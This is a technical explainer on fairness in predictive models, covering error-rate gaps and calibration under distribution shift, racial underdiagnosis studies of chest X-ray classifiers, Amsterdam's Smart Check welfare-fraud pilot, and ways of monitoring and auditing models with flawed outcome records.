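| Model misjudges B, postcode left out of the controls | 26.9 | 26.9 | No | 0 |
| Score merges risks of 0.30 and 0.70 | 35.9 | 0 | No | 23.9 |
| Bank scores by postcode alone | 79.1 | 0 | Yes | 18.9 |

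The bank that scores by postcode gets the same results as the correct model on both simpler tests. Only the benchmark shows that 60 of the bank's 79 points come from ignoring the rest of the file.

*Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) notes that the best possible classifier in Chen and colleagues' division of errors is typically not available in practice, so the benchmark stands in for it. A benchmark that outperforms the deployed model proves that the model could be better, but one that only matches it may have the same faults, especially if both were trained on the same small sample of some group.

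The benchmark's gap is also only an estimate of the gap that correct scores would leave, and it can be too large or too small. If the benchmark lacked a useful covariate, as in the earlier example where B's false positive rate fell to 22.2 per cent, its gap would be 18.4 points, which is 5.5 points too small. The auditor should therefore choose the benchmark by how well it predicts in each group, not by the size of its gap.

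For models of how students learn, *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (2026) similarly recommends comparison with the best available model, paired comparisons, and results for each group as well as for all students. It also recommends modeling group differences flexibly, because a model that misses part of these differences overstates the minimum sacrifice needed to remove a gap, even if the model is calibrated.

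*Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) calculates the highest accuracy any model could reach while satisfying a fairness condition such as equal error rates, assuming perfect knowledge of the population. It attributes that limit to the data, and any further loss of accuracy to the developers' choices. On standard datasets, the best existing methods for enforcing fairness came close to the limit, so further work on those methods would gain little there. The limit measures how much accuracy a designer must give up for parity, whereas the lender's auditor wants to know how large the gap in error rates would be if every score were right and nobody enforced parity.

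## What did correcting for group differences show in chest X-ray classifiers?

Since 2021, researchers have disagreed about whether chest X-ray classifiers are biased against Black patients and other under-served groups. Error rates differ between the groups, either because the models are faulty or because the patients differ. One team tried to find out which by resampling the test data so that the groups matched. The gap in error rates nearly disappeared for one label but remained for another.

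### The finding of underdiagnosis

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained neural networks on three public collections of X-rays, separately and combined. They studied the label "no finding", meaning that none of the listed diseases is present. A false positive for this label is an ill patient whom the model classifies as healthy, and they called the false positive rate the underdiagnosis rate. They worried mainly about triage, where a patient wrongly classified as healthy waits longer to see a doctor.

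In MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and people with Medicaid, public insurance for low-income Americans. It was often higher still for people in two of these groups. The results for women and younger patients were similar in CheXpert, a collection from Stanford. In the third collection, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates, but the test data included few people over 80.

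Groups whose ill members were more often labelled "no finding" (false positives) had their healthy members labelled ill less often (false negatives). Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argued that random errors would raise both rates and that only selective underdiagnosis fits this pattern. But by Camp's theorem, correct scores can also produce it, along with a higher PPV, in a group where the outcome is more common. Young patients are more often healthy, and "no finding" predictions were right more often for them than for older patients, so the age gap looks much as it would if every score were correct.

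### The objection

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that the groups differed in age, in how common each disease was, and perhaps in how accurate their labels were. Among women over 40 in CheXpert, 7 per cent of White women and 9 per cent of Black women had no finding. Among women under 40, the figures were 15 and 21 per cent. They argued that we should expect a single threshold to produce unequal error rates in groups that differ this much. Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) made a similar objection in a second letter, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*.

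Bernhardt and colleagues also objected to the test labels. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had split each collection at random, so any labeling errors would appear in both the training and test data. If doctors overlook disease more often in Black patients, a model that repeats their mistakes will match the faulty test labels and look fair, while one that detects the overlooked disease will look biased. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had warned that the labels might contain doctors' biases, which they feared the models would amplify.

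### Redrawing the test sets

All three people who wrote the first letter later worked on *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023). The experiment used 127,118 X-rays from CheXpert and 183,207 from MIMIC-CXR. The team trained DenseNet-121, a standard image-recognition network, on each collection. For each label, they set one threshold to give a false positive rate of 20 per cent across all patients.

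They studied "no finding" and pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. In MIMIC-CXR, 38 per cent of Black patients' X-rays and 29 per cent of White patients' had no finding. An effusion showed in 16 per cent of Black patients' X-rays and 27 per cent of White patients'. Black patients were also younger on average in both collections.

To correct for these differences, Glocker and colleagues drew new test sets from the original ones, sampling some X-rays more than once. The new sets had equal numbers from each racial group, and the groups had similar ages and disease prevalence. This resampling has much the same purpose as reweighting. The table shows error rates in the original and redrawn sets, in per cent.

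| Label and collection | FPR, White | FPR, Black | FNR, White | FNR, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finding, CheXpert | 20 → 20 | 23 → 20 | 21 → 20 | 16 → 19 |
| No finding, MIMIC-CXR | 19 → 20 | 25 → 21 | 25 → 26 | 20 → 23 |
| Pleural effusion, CheXpert | 21 → 21 | 16 → 18 | 23 → 22 | 29 → 28 |
| Pleural effusion, MIMIC-CXR | 22 → 22 | 15 → 16 | 16 → 15 | 21 → 20 |

For "no finding", the gap in false positive rates fell from 3 points to zero in CheXpert and from 6 points to 1 in MIMIC-CXR. For effusion, it fell only from 5 points to 3 in CheXpert and from 7 to 6 in MIMIC-CXR. False negatives are the more worrying errors for effusion, but the gap in false negative rates did not shrink, and the models still missed a larger share of effusions in Black patients.

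Glocker and colleagues concluded that the models were worse at detecting effusion in Black patients. The CheXpert results support this, since the AUC in the redrawn set was 0.85 for Black patients and 0.87 for White patients. But in MIMIC-CXR it was 0.90 for Black patients and 0.89 for White patients. That model separated Black patients with and without effusions just as well as it did White patients, but its threshold fell at a different point in Black patients' range of scores. A lower threshold for Black patients would have caught more effusions but also caused more false alarms.

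### What the redrawn sets controlled for

Making a label equally common in both groups can't by itself change an error rate, so the "no finding" gap must have narrowed mainly because the new sets matched the groups on age or changed the mix of diseases among the ill. The change in disease mix is a plausible explanation. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that effusion was less common among ill patients whom their models classified as healthy than among all ill patients, which suggests that effusions are relatively hard to overlook. In Glocker and colleagues' MIMIC-CXR test data, effusions appear in 38 per cent of White patients' X-rays with some finding, but in 26 per cent of Black patients'.

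Glocker and colleagues matched patients partly on the outcome and not on the images, which are the models' covariates, so the experiment does not isolate covariate shift between groups. Their result supports the narrower claim that the models' errors on "no finding" were about equally common in Black and White patients once age and disease were balanced.

Closing the gap in error rates also does not show that the scores were calibrated. Suppose a model had false positive and false negative rates of 20 per cent for both Black and White women under 40 in CheXpert. Because 21 per cent of the Black women and 15 per cent of the White women had no finding, a prediction of "no finding" would be right for 52 per cent of the Black women who received it and 41 per cent of the White women. If the error rates also matched at every other threshold, a Black woman would be more likely to have no finding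 than a White woman with the same score, so the scores would be miscalibrated for at least one group.

Conversely, correct scores might explain the remaining gap for effusion. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* showed that models can detect a patient's race from an X-ray. Effusions were less common among Black patients, and a model that had learned this difference could be calibrated for both groups and still give Black patients lower scores. Redrawing the test set would not change those scores. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that their models used race, although the effusion scores of Black and White patients still differed significantly in the redrawn CheXpert set. Calibration curves for each group would help distinguish a correct adjustment from an error, but the study compared AUCs and error rates.

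The original gap affects patients whatever its cause, because hospitals treat the people who arrive, not a balanced sample. The MIMIC-CXR test data included 6,891 X-rays of Black patients with some finding. At the threshold used, the model wrongly classified about 400 more of these X-rays as clear than it would have at its underdiagnosis rate for White patients. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argued in 2021 that underdiagnosis rates should be equal even when prevalence differs, because the patients a model misses are still at a disadvantage.

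### Swapping the training data

Glocker and colleagues also tested each model on the other collection. If a model had picked up a bias from its own training data, a model trained elsewhere should have shown different gaps. The "no finding" gaps did not change. The false positive rate was still 23 per cent for Black patients and 20 per cent for White patients in CheXpert, and 25 and 19 per cent in MIMIC-CXR. For effusion, the gap narrowed from 5 points to 3 in CheXpert and widened from 7 to 8 in MIMIC-CXR. Glocker and colleagues took this as a sign that the make-up of the test sets, rather than bias in the models, might be causing the gaps.

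This is good evidence against a fault found in only one collection, but much weaker evidence against a fault that both share. Both collections come from American hospitals and use labels that software extracted from radiologists' written reports. If the reports in both omit the same diseases in the same groups, swapping the training data does not remove the problem.

The labels can be very poor. In *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth*, Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues (2026) had radiologists check 2,160 MIMIC-CXR studies for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. The radiologists confirmed it in 1,080, but only 14 of those had a positive label. Of the 1,998 studies labelled "no finding", 979 showed an enlarged heart, usually because the report hadn't mentioned it. The researchers matched the sample so that half the patients had the condition, so these shares don't apply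 to the whole collection. The comparison also doesn't show whether reports omit findings more often for one racial group than another. If they do, balancing the test set can't correct the resulting error rates.

Mottez, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *From Detection to Mitigation*, judged that label noise was probably not a major cause of differences between groups, because eight radiologists had disagreed with the majority view about equally often for White patients (9.6 per cent) and Asian patients (8.7 per cent). But the comparison included no figure for Black patients, and it could not detect mistakes that all the radiologists made.

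### Cardiomegaly and the direction of the gap

In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on an expanded version of CheXpert. It missed 40 per cent of cardiomegaly cases in Black patients and 57 per cent in White patients. The false positive rates were 11 and 6 per cent, and the AUCs were nearly equal. The model therefore did not underdiagnose Black patients relative to White patients for every condition.

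Mottez and colleagues found that cardiomegaly is more common among Black patients in CheXpert (18.3 per cent) than among White patients (11.5 per cent). Effusion is less common among Black patients, and "no finding" is more common. For each of the three labels, false positive rates are higher and false negative rates lower in whichever group has that label more often. We would expect this pattern from correct scores, but a model that used race as a rough proxy for disease could also produce it.

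Bissoto and colleagues also found that age and race do not fully describe X-rays. Their model missed 41 per cent of cardiomegaly cases when the beam passed from back to front and 54 per cent when it passed from front to back, a view that makes the heart look larger. When an algorithm grouped similar images, the share of cases missed ranged from 2 to 90 per cent across the groups. Glocker and colleagues had not balanced their test sets for the direction of the beam, so differences in direction might account for some of the remaining gap. According to *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024), correcting for how X-rays are taken reduces underdiagnosis bias.

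Sutariya and Petersen (2026) write in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* that the disparities tend to disappear once researchers control for age, sex and the distribution of disease. This claim is too strong, given the results for effusion. In their own MIMIC-CXR test set, which had 35 positive cases of each label for each of four racial groups, the AUC still differed between groups by 0.03 on average. With so few cases, chance alone could produce a difference that size.

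### Foundation models

The clearest evidence of a fault in a model comes from a later comparison on balanced data. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2023), Glocker, Jones and colleagues examined a foundation model (a large network trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks) that had learned from more than 800,000 chest X-rays. They used CheXpert to train three small classifiers on the model's output, then compared them with their earlier DenseNet-121 on the same redrawn test sets.

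The measure of performance was Youden's J, which is 1 minus the sum of the false positive and false negative rates. For the classifiers built on the foundation model, J for "no finding" was about 7 to 8 per cent lower for women than the average over all subgroups. For effusion it was about 11 to 12 per cent lower for Black patients. The DenseNet-121, used as a benchmark, had much smaller disparities and better overall performance. Since the patients, X-rays and labels were the same for every model, the mix of patients can't by itself explain why the foundation model's gaps were wider.

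The study did not establish what caused the fault. More than 700,000 of the foundation model's training X-rays came from India, which may have contributed. The model's developers kept its weights private, so Glocker and colleagues could not retrain it on CheXpert as they had the DenseNet-121. A 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, nevertheless cites these results as an example of bias inherited from imbalanced training data.

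In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared CheXzero with three radiologists on 666 CheXpert images. CheXzero learned from X-rays and their reports, without disease labels. For three conditions, including effusion, it was about as accurate as the radiologists or better, but its false negative rates differed more by sex, age and race than theirs did. If the patients alone had caused these gaps, we would expect the radiologists to show similar ones. But the racial comparison probably rests on very few Black patients. About 5 per cent of all CheXpert images come from Black patients, and at that rate the test set would contain fewer than 40 such images.

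## What happens when the people scored differ from the training data?

When Glocker and colleagues swapped the training data of their X-ray models, the racial gaps in false positive rates moved by at most 2 percentage points. Gaps in other models have moved more. A gap can widen, close or change direction after launch even if nobody alters the model. What happens to it depends on whether the change is in people's covariates, their base rates, or the link between covariates and outcome.

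### The same scores, new borrowers

Suppose the lender's scores are correct at launch, and rising rents then push more people into debt. In each group, the true risk of 100 of every 1,000 borrowers rises from 0.10 to 0.70. Borrowers with the same information in their files still have the same risk as before, so this is covariate shift at deployment.

| | A at launch | A later | B at launch | B later |
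|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers at 0.10 / 0.30 / 0.70 | 600 / 300 / 100 | 500 / 300 / 200 | 200 / 300 / 500 | 100 / 300 / 600 |
| Base rate | 22% | 28% | 46% | 52% |
| PPV | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| FPR | 3.8% | 8.3% | 27.8% | 37.5% |
| FNR | 68.2% | 50.0% | 23.9% | 19.2% |

Every score still matches the default rate in both groups. But the gap in false positive rates has grown from 23.9 to 29.2 percentage points, while the gap in false negative rates has shrunk from 44.3 to 30.8. The ratio of B's false positive rate to A's has fallen from 7.2 to 4.5. An auditor who saw only one of these figures might conclude that the model had become fairer or less fair, depending on the figure, even though only the amount people owe has changed.

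Calibration can also fail if the score is right only on average. Suppose the lender's model can't distinguish borrowers with a default risk of 0.30 from those with a risk of 0.70, but uses group membership to score them all at 0.40 in A and 0.55 in B. At launch, both scores are calibrated within their group. The rise in rents then adds 100 of the riskier borrowers to each group. Because A had fewer of them at launch, their share of the people with this score rises from 25 to 40 per cent in A, but only from 62.5 to 66.7 per cent in B. The default rate among people with this score is now 46 per cent in A and 56.7 per cent in B, so the score is 6 points too low in A and less than 2 points too low in B. A model that passes a check of group calibration before launch can therefore fail it later, with a larger error for one group.

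### When base rates change instead

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study label shift over time within each group. The base rate may change by a different amount in each group, but P(X | Y, A) stays fixed, so new defaulters and repayers have the same distribution of features as earlier defaulters and repayers, respectively, in their group.

A fixed model's error rates then can't change, because the same share of repayers, and of defaulters, have files that lead to a flag. The share of the group that the lender flags does change, because

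flag rate = base rate × (1 − FNR) + (1 − base rate) × FPR.

Suppose B's base rate rises from 46 to 60 per cent in this way. The error rates stay at 27.8 and 23.9 per cent, but the lender now flags 56.8 per cent of the group instead of 50, and the positive predictive value rises from 70 to 80.4 per cent. Each point added to the base rate adds 0.48 points to the flag rate in B and 0.28 in A. Asiaee and Aryan prove that if a useful classifier starts with equal flag rates in two groups, a change in base rates will make the flag rates unequal unless the base rates change in exactly the right proportion.

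They conclude that equalized odds is an attractive criterion where base rates are likely to shift. However, the error rates stay the same only as long as the lender goes on using outdated scores, because under this kind of shift a borrower with the same file has a different risk of default. Borrowers in B who score 0.30 now default at a rate of 43 per cent, above the lender's threshold of 0.40. If the lender corrects its scores, it will phone these borrowers too, and B's false positive rate will rise to 66.7 per cent.

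The formula lets the lender estimate a new base rate before any of the new loans has ended. If the lender now flags 56.8 per cent of B, it can subtract the false positive rate of 27.8 per cent and divide by the 48.3-point difference between the shares of defaulters and repayers it flags. The estimated base rate is then 60 per cent. Asiaee and Aryan use such estimates to correct the scores and choose new thresholds that make the flag rates equal.

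The lender has to be right about the kind of shift, however. After rents rose, it flagged 60 per cent of B, and the same calculation would give a base rate of 67 per cent when the true rate was 52 per cent. The lender could not detect this error from the flag rate alone.

### Limits on how far a gap can move

A designer rarely knows how a population will change, but may be willing to assume that it won't change by more than some amount. In *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022), Chen, Raab and colleagues set a limit on how far each group may drift from the original data, then look for the worst gap possible within those limits. If a gap can grow only at some maximum rate per unit of drift, the new gap is at most the old gap plus the sum, over all groups, of that rate times the group's limit.

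For a gap in flag rates between two groups under covariate shift, the limit is

new gap ≤ old gap + √(β_A(1 − β_A) × V_A) + √(β_B(1 − β_B) × V_B).

Here β is the share of a group that the lender flags at launch, and V is the variance of the weights that Shimodaira's method would use to make the group's old members resemble its new ones. A group is most exposed when the lender flags about half of it, because β(1 − β) is largest at β = 1/2.

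For the rise in rents, V is 0.117 in A and 0.070 in B, so the two added terms are 10.2 and 13.2 points. The gap in flag rates was 40 points at launch (10 per cent against 50), and the formula limits it to 63.5 points afterwards. The actual gap is still 40 points, because the flag rate rises by 10 points in both groups. The formula's limit on A's change is nearly exact, but its limit on the gap is loose because it covers the case where the groups move in opposite directions.

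False negative rates are harder to handle, since a change in covariates also changes who the defaulters are. Chen and colleagues find the highest and lowest false negative rate each group could reach and use the pair with the largest gap. They also point out that error-rate gaps don't change when P(X | Y) is stable within each group, a result that Asiaee and Aryan made their main theorem four years later.

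In one study, researchers trained income classifiers for separate states on American census data from 2014 and reused them on data from 2018. The example shows how accuracy can fall while the gap in flag rates grows. The researchers report that they could estimate useful bounds on real data even where their assumptions held only approximately. But before seeing the new population, someone has to choose a budget for how far it may differ from the training data, and a budget that is too small makes the guarantee worthless.

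### Moving a model to a new hospital

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether models that are fair in one hospital stay fair in others. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR X-rays from Boston, one for each combination of four labels, four ways of dividing patients (by age, race, sex, and sex together with race), six training methods, 12 settings and three random starts. They measured gaps in underdiagnosis between groups, meaning gaps in false positives for "no finding" and in false negatives for three diseases.

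Ordinary training left gaps in error rates of up to 30 points between age groups. Some training methods, including ones that remove demographic information from the network's internal representation of an image, could close the gaps in the Boston data with little loss of AUC. For "no finding", smaller gaps in error rates went with larger differences in calibration, as expected from the impossibility results.

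Yang and colleagues then applied the models to X-rays from other collections. A model with a high AUC in Boston usually had a high AUC there too, but fairness was much less predictable. For effusion and age, the correlation between the fairness gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was 0.98. For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50, so the models that looked fairest in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative in 5 of the 16 combinations of label and grouping, and positive but below 0.5 in another 3.

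In the other eight combinations, fairness carried over at least moderately well, so a gap measured elsewhere gives a hospital some information, but not enough to rely on. The study also doesn't show which kind of shift made fairness carry over poorly, because both the images and the base rates differed significantly between collections. Only one of the five outside collections, CheXpert, records race, so the racial results cover a single transfer, from Boston to Stanford.

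A hospital that does not yet have labelled images of its own needs another way to choose a model. Yang and colleagues found that the fairest models at new sites were often those whose internal representations contained the least information about patients' demographic attributes.

*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) defines fairness as stability when the distribution of groups changes. It gives a method for training classifiers whose guarantees hold for any demographic make-up, even one not known in advance. That would help a lender whose customers become younger. Whether it would help in the hospital comparison is less clear, because patients within the same demographic group also differed from place to place.

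### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019, Amsterdam's welfare department began designing Smart Check, a model for deciding which benefit applications needed an investigation. Investigators can demand bank records and visit people at home. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), investigators find no wrongdoing in more than half of these cases. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and select them more accurately.

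Amsterdam's welfare fraud model used 15 covariates, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out nationality, sex and age. Its developers trained it on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that examined the model, wrote in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* that more than half of the training records were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of the beneficiary population. The developers had therefore trained the model on people whom somebody already found suspicious, but planned to use it on everyone who applied.

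Lighthouse Reports published the first four rows below for the original model. The other two follow from them by arithmetic.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| FPR | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate (1 − PPV) | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Base rate (calculated) | 47.0% | 59.7% |
| FNR (calculated) | 55.6% | 40.8% |

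Lighthouse Reports does not name the dataset behind these rates. The base rates of 47 and 60 per cent fit the training and test data, and look far too high for ordinary applicants. But 17.68 is about 1.3 times 13.70, and the newsroom gives the same ratio for a later trial on recent applications, which suggests the rates may come from that trial. In either case, 43.88 per cent is not a reliable estimate of the chance that an honest non-Dutch applicant would have faced an investigation once the system went live.

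The model looked biased against non-Dutch applicants on false positive rate and against Dutch applicants on false discovery rate, the same pattern as in COMPAS. Both error-rate ratios (1.70 and 1.36) were above Camp's floors (1.31 and 1.27). Correct scores could have produced the whole table, but so could a biased model or caseworkers who had labelled non-Dutch applicants more harshly.

The city next ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and staff rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city measured fairness by the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. Non-Dutch applicants were 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch applicants, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one.

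To correct this, the developers reweighted the training data. Among investigation-worthy cases, they gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones, and among the other cases they did the reverse. The retrained model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of the two groups, but the gap in false discovery rates grew, as did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. Better covariates can narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in calling trade-offs between fairness measures mathematically guaranteed when base rates differ. In the system's public Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, the city stated that the model treated groups more equally than the city's existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

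The live pilot ran from April to July 2023 according to the register, and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than men, although the original model had been more likely to wrongly flag men. It also led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that the pilot was over. Amsterdam went back to using caseworkers, who were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, according to the city's own analysis.

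The reporters found the cause of the model's decline hard to identify. They suspected that the threshold was too low, because the training data contained so many more cases worth investigating than real life, and noted that the city could easily have raised it. They found the gap's reversal harder to explain.

We can narrow down the cause a little from the published figures. The city's measure equals the false positive rate times (1 − base rate), so it changes with the base rate even when the false positive rate doesn't. If the retrained model wrongly flagged equal shares of both groups at the base rates in the table, its false positive rate must have been about 1.3 times as high for non-Dutch applicants. If both base rates had then dropped to a similar low level in the pilot and nothing else had changed, non-Dutch applicants would again have been about 1.3 times as likely to be wrongly flagged.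 Instead, the model wrongly flagged a larger share of Dutch applicants. Base rates alone could explain that only if they were very unequal. If 5 per cent of Dutch applicants were investigation-worthy, for example, more than 28 per cent of non-Dutch applicants would have to be.

Covariate shift seems a more likely cause, though nobody has published the data to test this. Caseworkers had singled out the Dutch people whom investigators cleared in the past, so those people may not have been much like ordinary Dutch applicants. The reweighting could have made things worse. The model had no access to nationality, so the reweighting had to work through covariates that were correlated with nationality in the old investigations. If those correlations were different among all applicants, the reweighting could have overcorrected.

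Chance may also have contributed to the difference. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men, a rate 22 per cent higher for women would mean that it wrongly flagged 12.2 per cent of them. That difference would be only 1.4 standard errors.

With individual records, an auditor could have reweighted the old data to resemble the pilot's applicants and seen how much of the reversal remained. European data protection law prevented the city from sharing those records, so it ran the reporters' code itself and returned totals. The city also failed to reproduce its own split between training and test data, so even the totals are somewhat uncertain.

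### Monitoring a model in use

In 2020, Short and Mohler designed an early system for tracking such changes as they happen. It updates its estimate of the relationship between covariates and outcome after each person, using a Kalman filter, a standard way of tracking a changing quantity from noisy observations. It also keeps a running estimate of the distribution of covariates in each group, giving older records gradually less weight. From these estimates, it simulates people in each group and calculates the expected false positive and false negative rates. If the expected gap between groups is too large, it searches for model coefficients that would shrink the gap without losing too much accuracy.

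Only the first estimate needs outcomes, so a lender could in principle use its new applicants' files to predict a gap while their loans are still running, provided that the link between files and default has not changed.

One simulation shows why a yearly average isn't enough. Two groups' average covariates gradually swapped. Over the last 9,000 people, an uncorrected model had false positive rates of 38 and 37 per cent for the two groups and false negative rates of 24 and 27 per cent, which most auditors would accept. But in a moving window of 2,000 people, the gaps were large, favouring one group early on and the other later.

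The tracker did worse on the COMPAS records. When Short and Mohler processed these in date order, the coefficients jumped near the end, probably because the tracker adapted to a mistake in ProPublica's two-year dataset as if it were a real trend. The dataset counted everyone screened from 2 April 2014 onwards as a reoffender. After they removed those records, the version that didn't use race kept the gap small by flagging only 17 people, so it missed 97 per cent of Black reoffenders and nearly all white ones. The method also assumes that each outcome is known immediately after the prediction, but a lender may wait years to learn who defaults.

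*Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) surveys methods for checking fairness while a system runs. Without assumptions about how the world changes, it is easy to monitor whether outcomes have been fair over a finite run of decisions, but impossible to monitor whether they will be fair in the long run. Monitoring long-run fairness requires a model of the change, such as a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the present one.

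Roy and colleagues apply CUSUM, a method from quality control, to error-rate gaps in clinical models. It keeps a running total of how far each new measurement exceeds the expected value plus an allowance. The total never falls below zero, and an alarm sounds when it passes a set limit. If the lender expects a gap of 24 points, allows 2 more, and sets the limit at 10, then a rise in the gap to 29 points adds 3 to the total each month and triggers the alarm in the fourth month. A lower limit would catch the change sooner but cause more false alarms, so Roy and colleagues report the typical time to a false alarm and the delay in detecting a real change. They call their work an initial probe, not a validated tool for hospitals.

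Evidence from systems in everyday use is still scarce. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an independent audit of a public employment agency's system, is unusual because it covers five years of real decisions, so the auditors could follow disparities over time and through each stage of recruitment.

An alarm also doesn't identify the cause. The rise in rents would set off the lender's alarm in the fourth month even though every score was still correct. B's change in base rate made the scores wrong but would never set it off. The lender would need to monitor calibration in each group as well as the error rates, then use a test such as SHIFT to find out which borrowers had changed and how.

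## What can an audit not settle from the data it has?

A test such as SHIFT works only if the people the lender lists as defaulters really defaulted, the records include outcomes for everyone the model scored, and the auditor knows who belongs to which group. Real records often fail at least one of these conditions, and a larger sample of the same records doesn't help.

### Wrong outcome records

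Suppose A and B have the same risks, with 600 borrowers at 0.10, 300 at 0.30 and 100 at 0.70 in each group. The lender's staff wrongly record a fifth of B's repayers as defaulters, perhaps because they treat late paperwork as a missed payment. A group-aware model trained on these records scores B's borrowers at their recorded default rates of 0.28, 0.44 and 0.76. With a threshold of 0.40, the lender phones 100 borrowers in A and 400 in B.

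| | A | B, according to the records | B, in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 22% | 37.6% | 22% |
| FPR | 3.8% | 30.8% | 30.8% |
| FNR | 68.2% | 44.7% | 27.3% |
| PPV | 70% | 52% | 40% |

An auditor who has only the records finds that every score is exactly calibrated in both groups. B appears to have a higher base rate, so its higher false positive rate looks like a normal result of correct scores. If the auditor controls for X, the gap remains, and the auditor will probably attribute it to outcome shift, because borrowers with the same file seem more likely to default if they are in B. In reality, only 30 per cent of the borrowers who score 0.44 default, and the lender has no reason to phone them.

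The false positive rate is the same in both of B's columns because the repayers whom staff recorded correctly are a random four fifths of all repayers. In *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, Liao and Naghizadeh (2022) prove a general result of this kind for a firm whose data mislabel a fixed share of a disadvantaged group's qualified applicants as unqualified. If the firm uses these data to design a rule that accepts equal shares of each group's qualified applicants, the rule still does so when applicants are labeled correctly. Rules designed to equalize acceptance among unqualified applicants, or to satisfy equalized odds, can fail badly.

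This protection depends on the errors being random. If staff had misrecorded half of the 240 repayers whom the lender phoned, and nobody else, the recorded false positive rate would have been 18.2 per cent.

Records can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. A well-known example is an algorithm for allocating help with managing diseases, which Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019. According to *De-Biasing the Bias* (Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues, 2024), the algorithm contributed to racial and ethnic disparities in care because it used patients' past use of healthcare as a proxy for their medical need. Patients with poor access to care use less of it, and so cost less, than equally ill patients with better access. A score could therefore predict health costs perfectly in every group and still rank patients with poor access too low for their medical need.

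The auditor could not discover this by analyzing costs. They would need a direct measure of illness, such as test results, for at least a sample of patients in each group. Similarly, the lender's auditor could check bank statements for a random sample of borrowers in each group.

### Outcomes that nobody observed

The problem of selective labels arises when a decision determines whose outcomes are recorded. If a lender refuses loans to risky applicants, nobody finds out whether they would have repaid, whereas a lender that phones risky borrowers still finds out which of them repay.

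Suppose the lender refuses the 500 applicants in the original group B whose true risk is 0.70. Of the 500 it accepts, 110 default and 390 repay. B's false positive rate is zero if every refused applicant would have defaulted, and 56.2 per cent if every one would have repaid. Its false negative rate could be anything from 18 to 100 per cent.

A fraud investigator has the opposite problem, because outcomes are known only for people who were investigated. The investigator can calculate the positive predictive value (PPV), but not how many fraud cases the model missed or how many honest people it did not flag. Amsterdam's training records also lacked outcomes for people who were not investigated.

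The auditor could guess the missing outcomes from those of accepted applicants with similar files. This works only if the decision depended on nothing outside the file. If a loan officer also turned away applicants who seemed evasive in person, borrowers may be safer than refused applicants with identical files. If the officer was also quicker to suspect members of B, the guesses will be wrong by different amounts in the two groups. The errors can persist for years because a firm that rejects a qualified applicant never sees that person succeed. Liao and Naghizadeh call this censored feedback.

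The lender could solve much of the problem by approving a small random sample of the refused applicants, say 50 of the 500. If 15 repaid, it would estimate that 150 of the 500 would have repaid, giving a false positive rate of 27.8 per cent, with a confidence interval from about 20 to 36 per cent. The lender would bear the losses on the 35 loans that were not repaid.

### Who gets into the dataset

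Even complete and accurate outcomes can mislead if the dataset leaves out part of the population. Pfohl and colleagues work out when the best possible model for the people in a dataset is also right about everyone else, which depends on what determines who is included.

| What inclusion depends on | Best group-aware model, applied to everyone |
|---|---|
| Covariates, group or both | Calibrated in each group |
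| Outcome only | Same outcome rate in every group at each score, but not calibrated |
| Outcome together with covariates or group | Neither is guaranteed |

The same holds for the best group-blind model under covariate shift between groups. Under outcome shift, a group-blind model has none of these guarantees.

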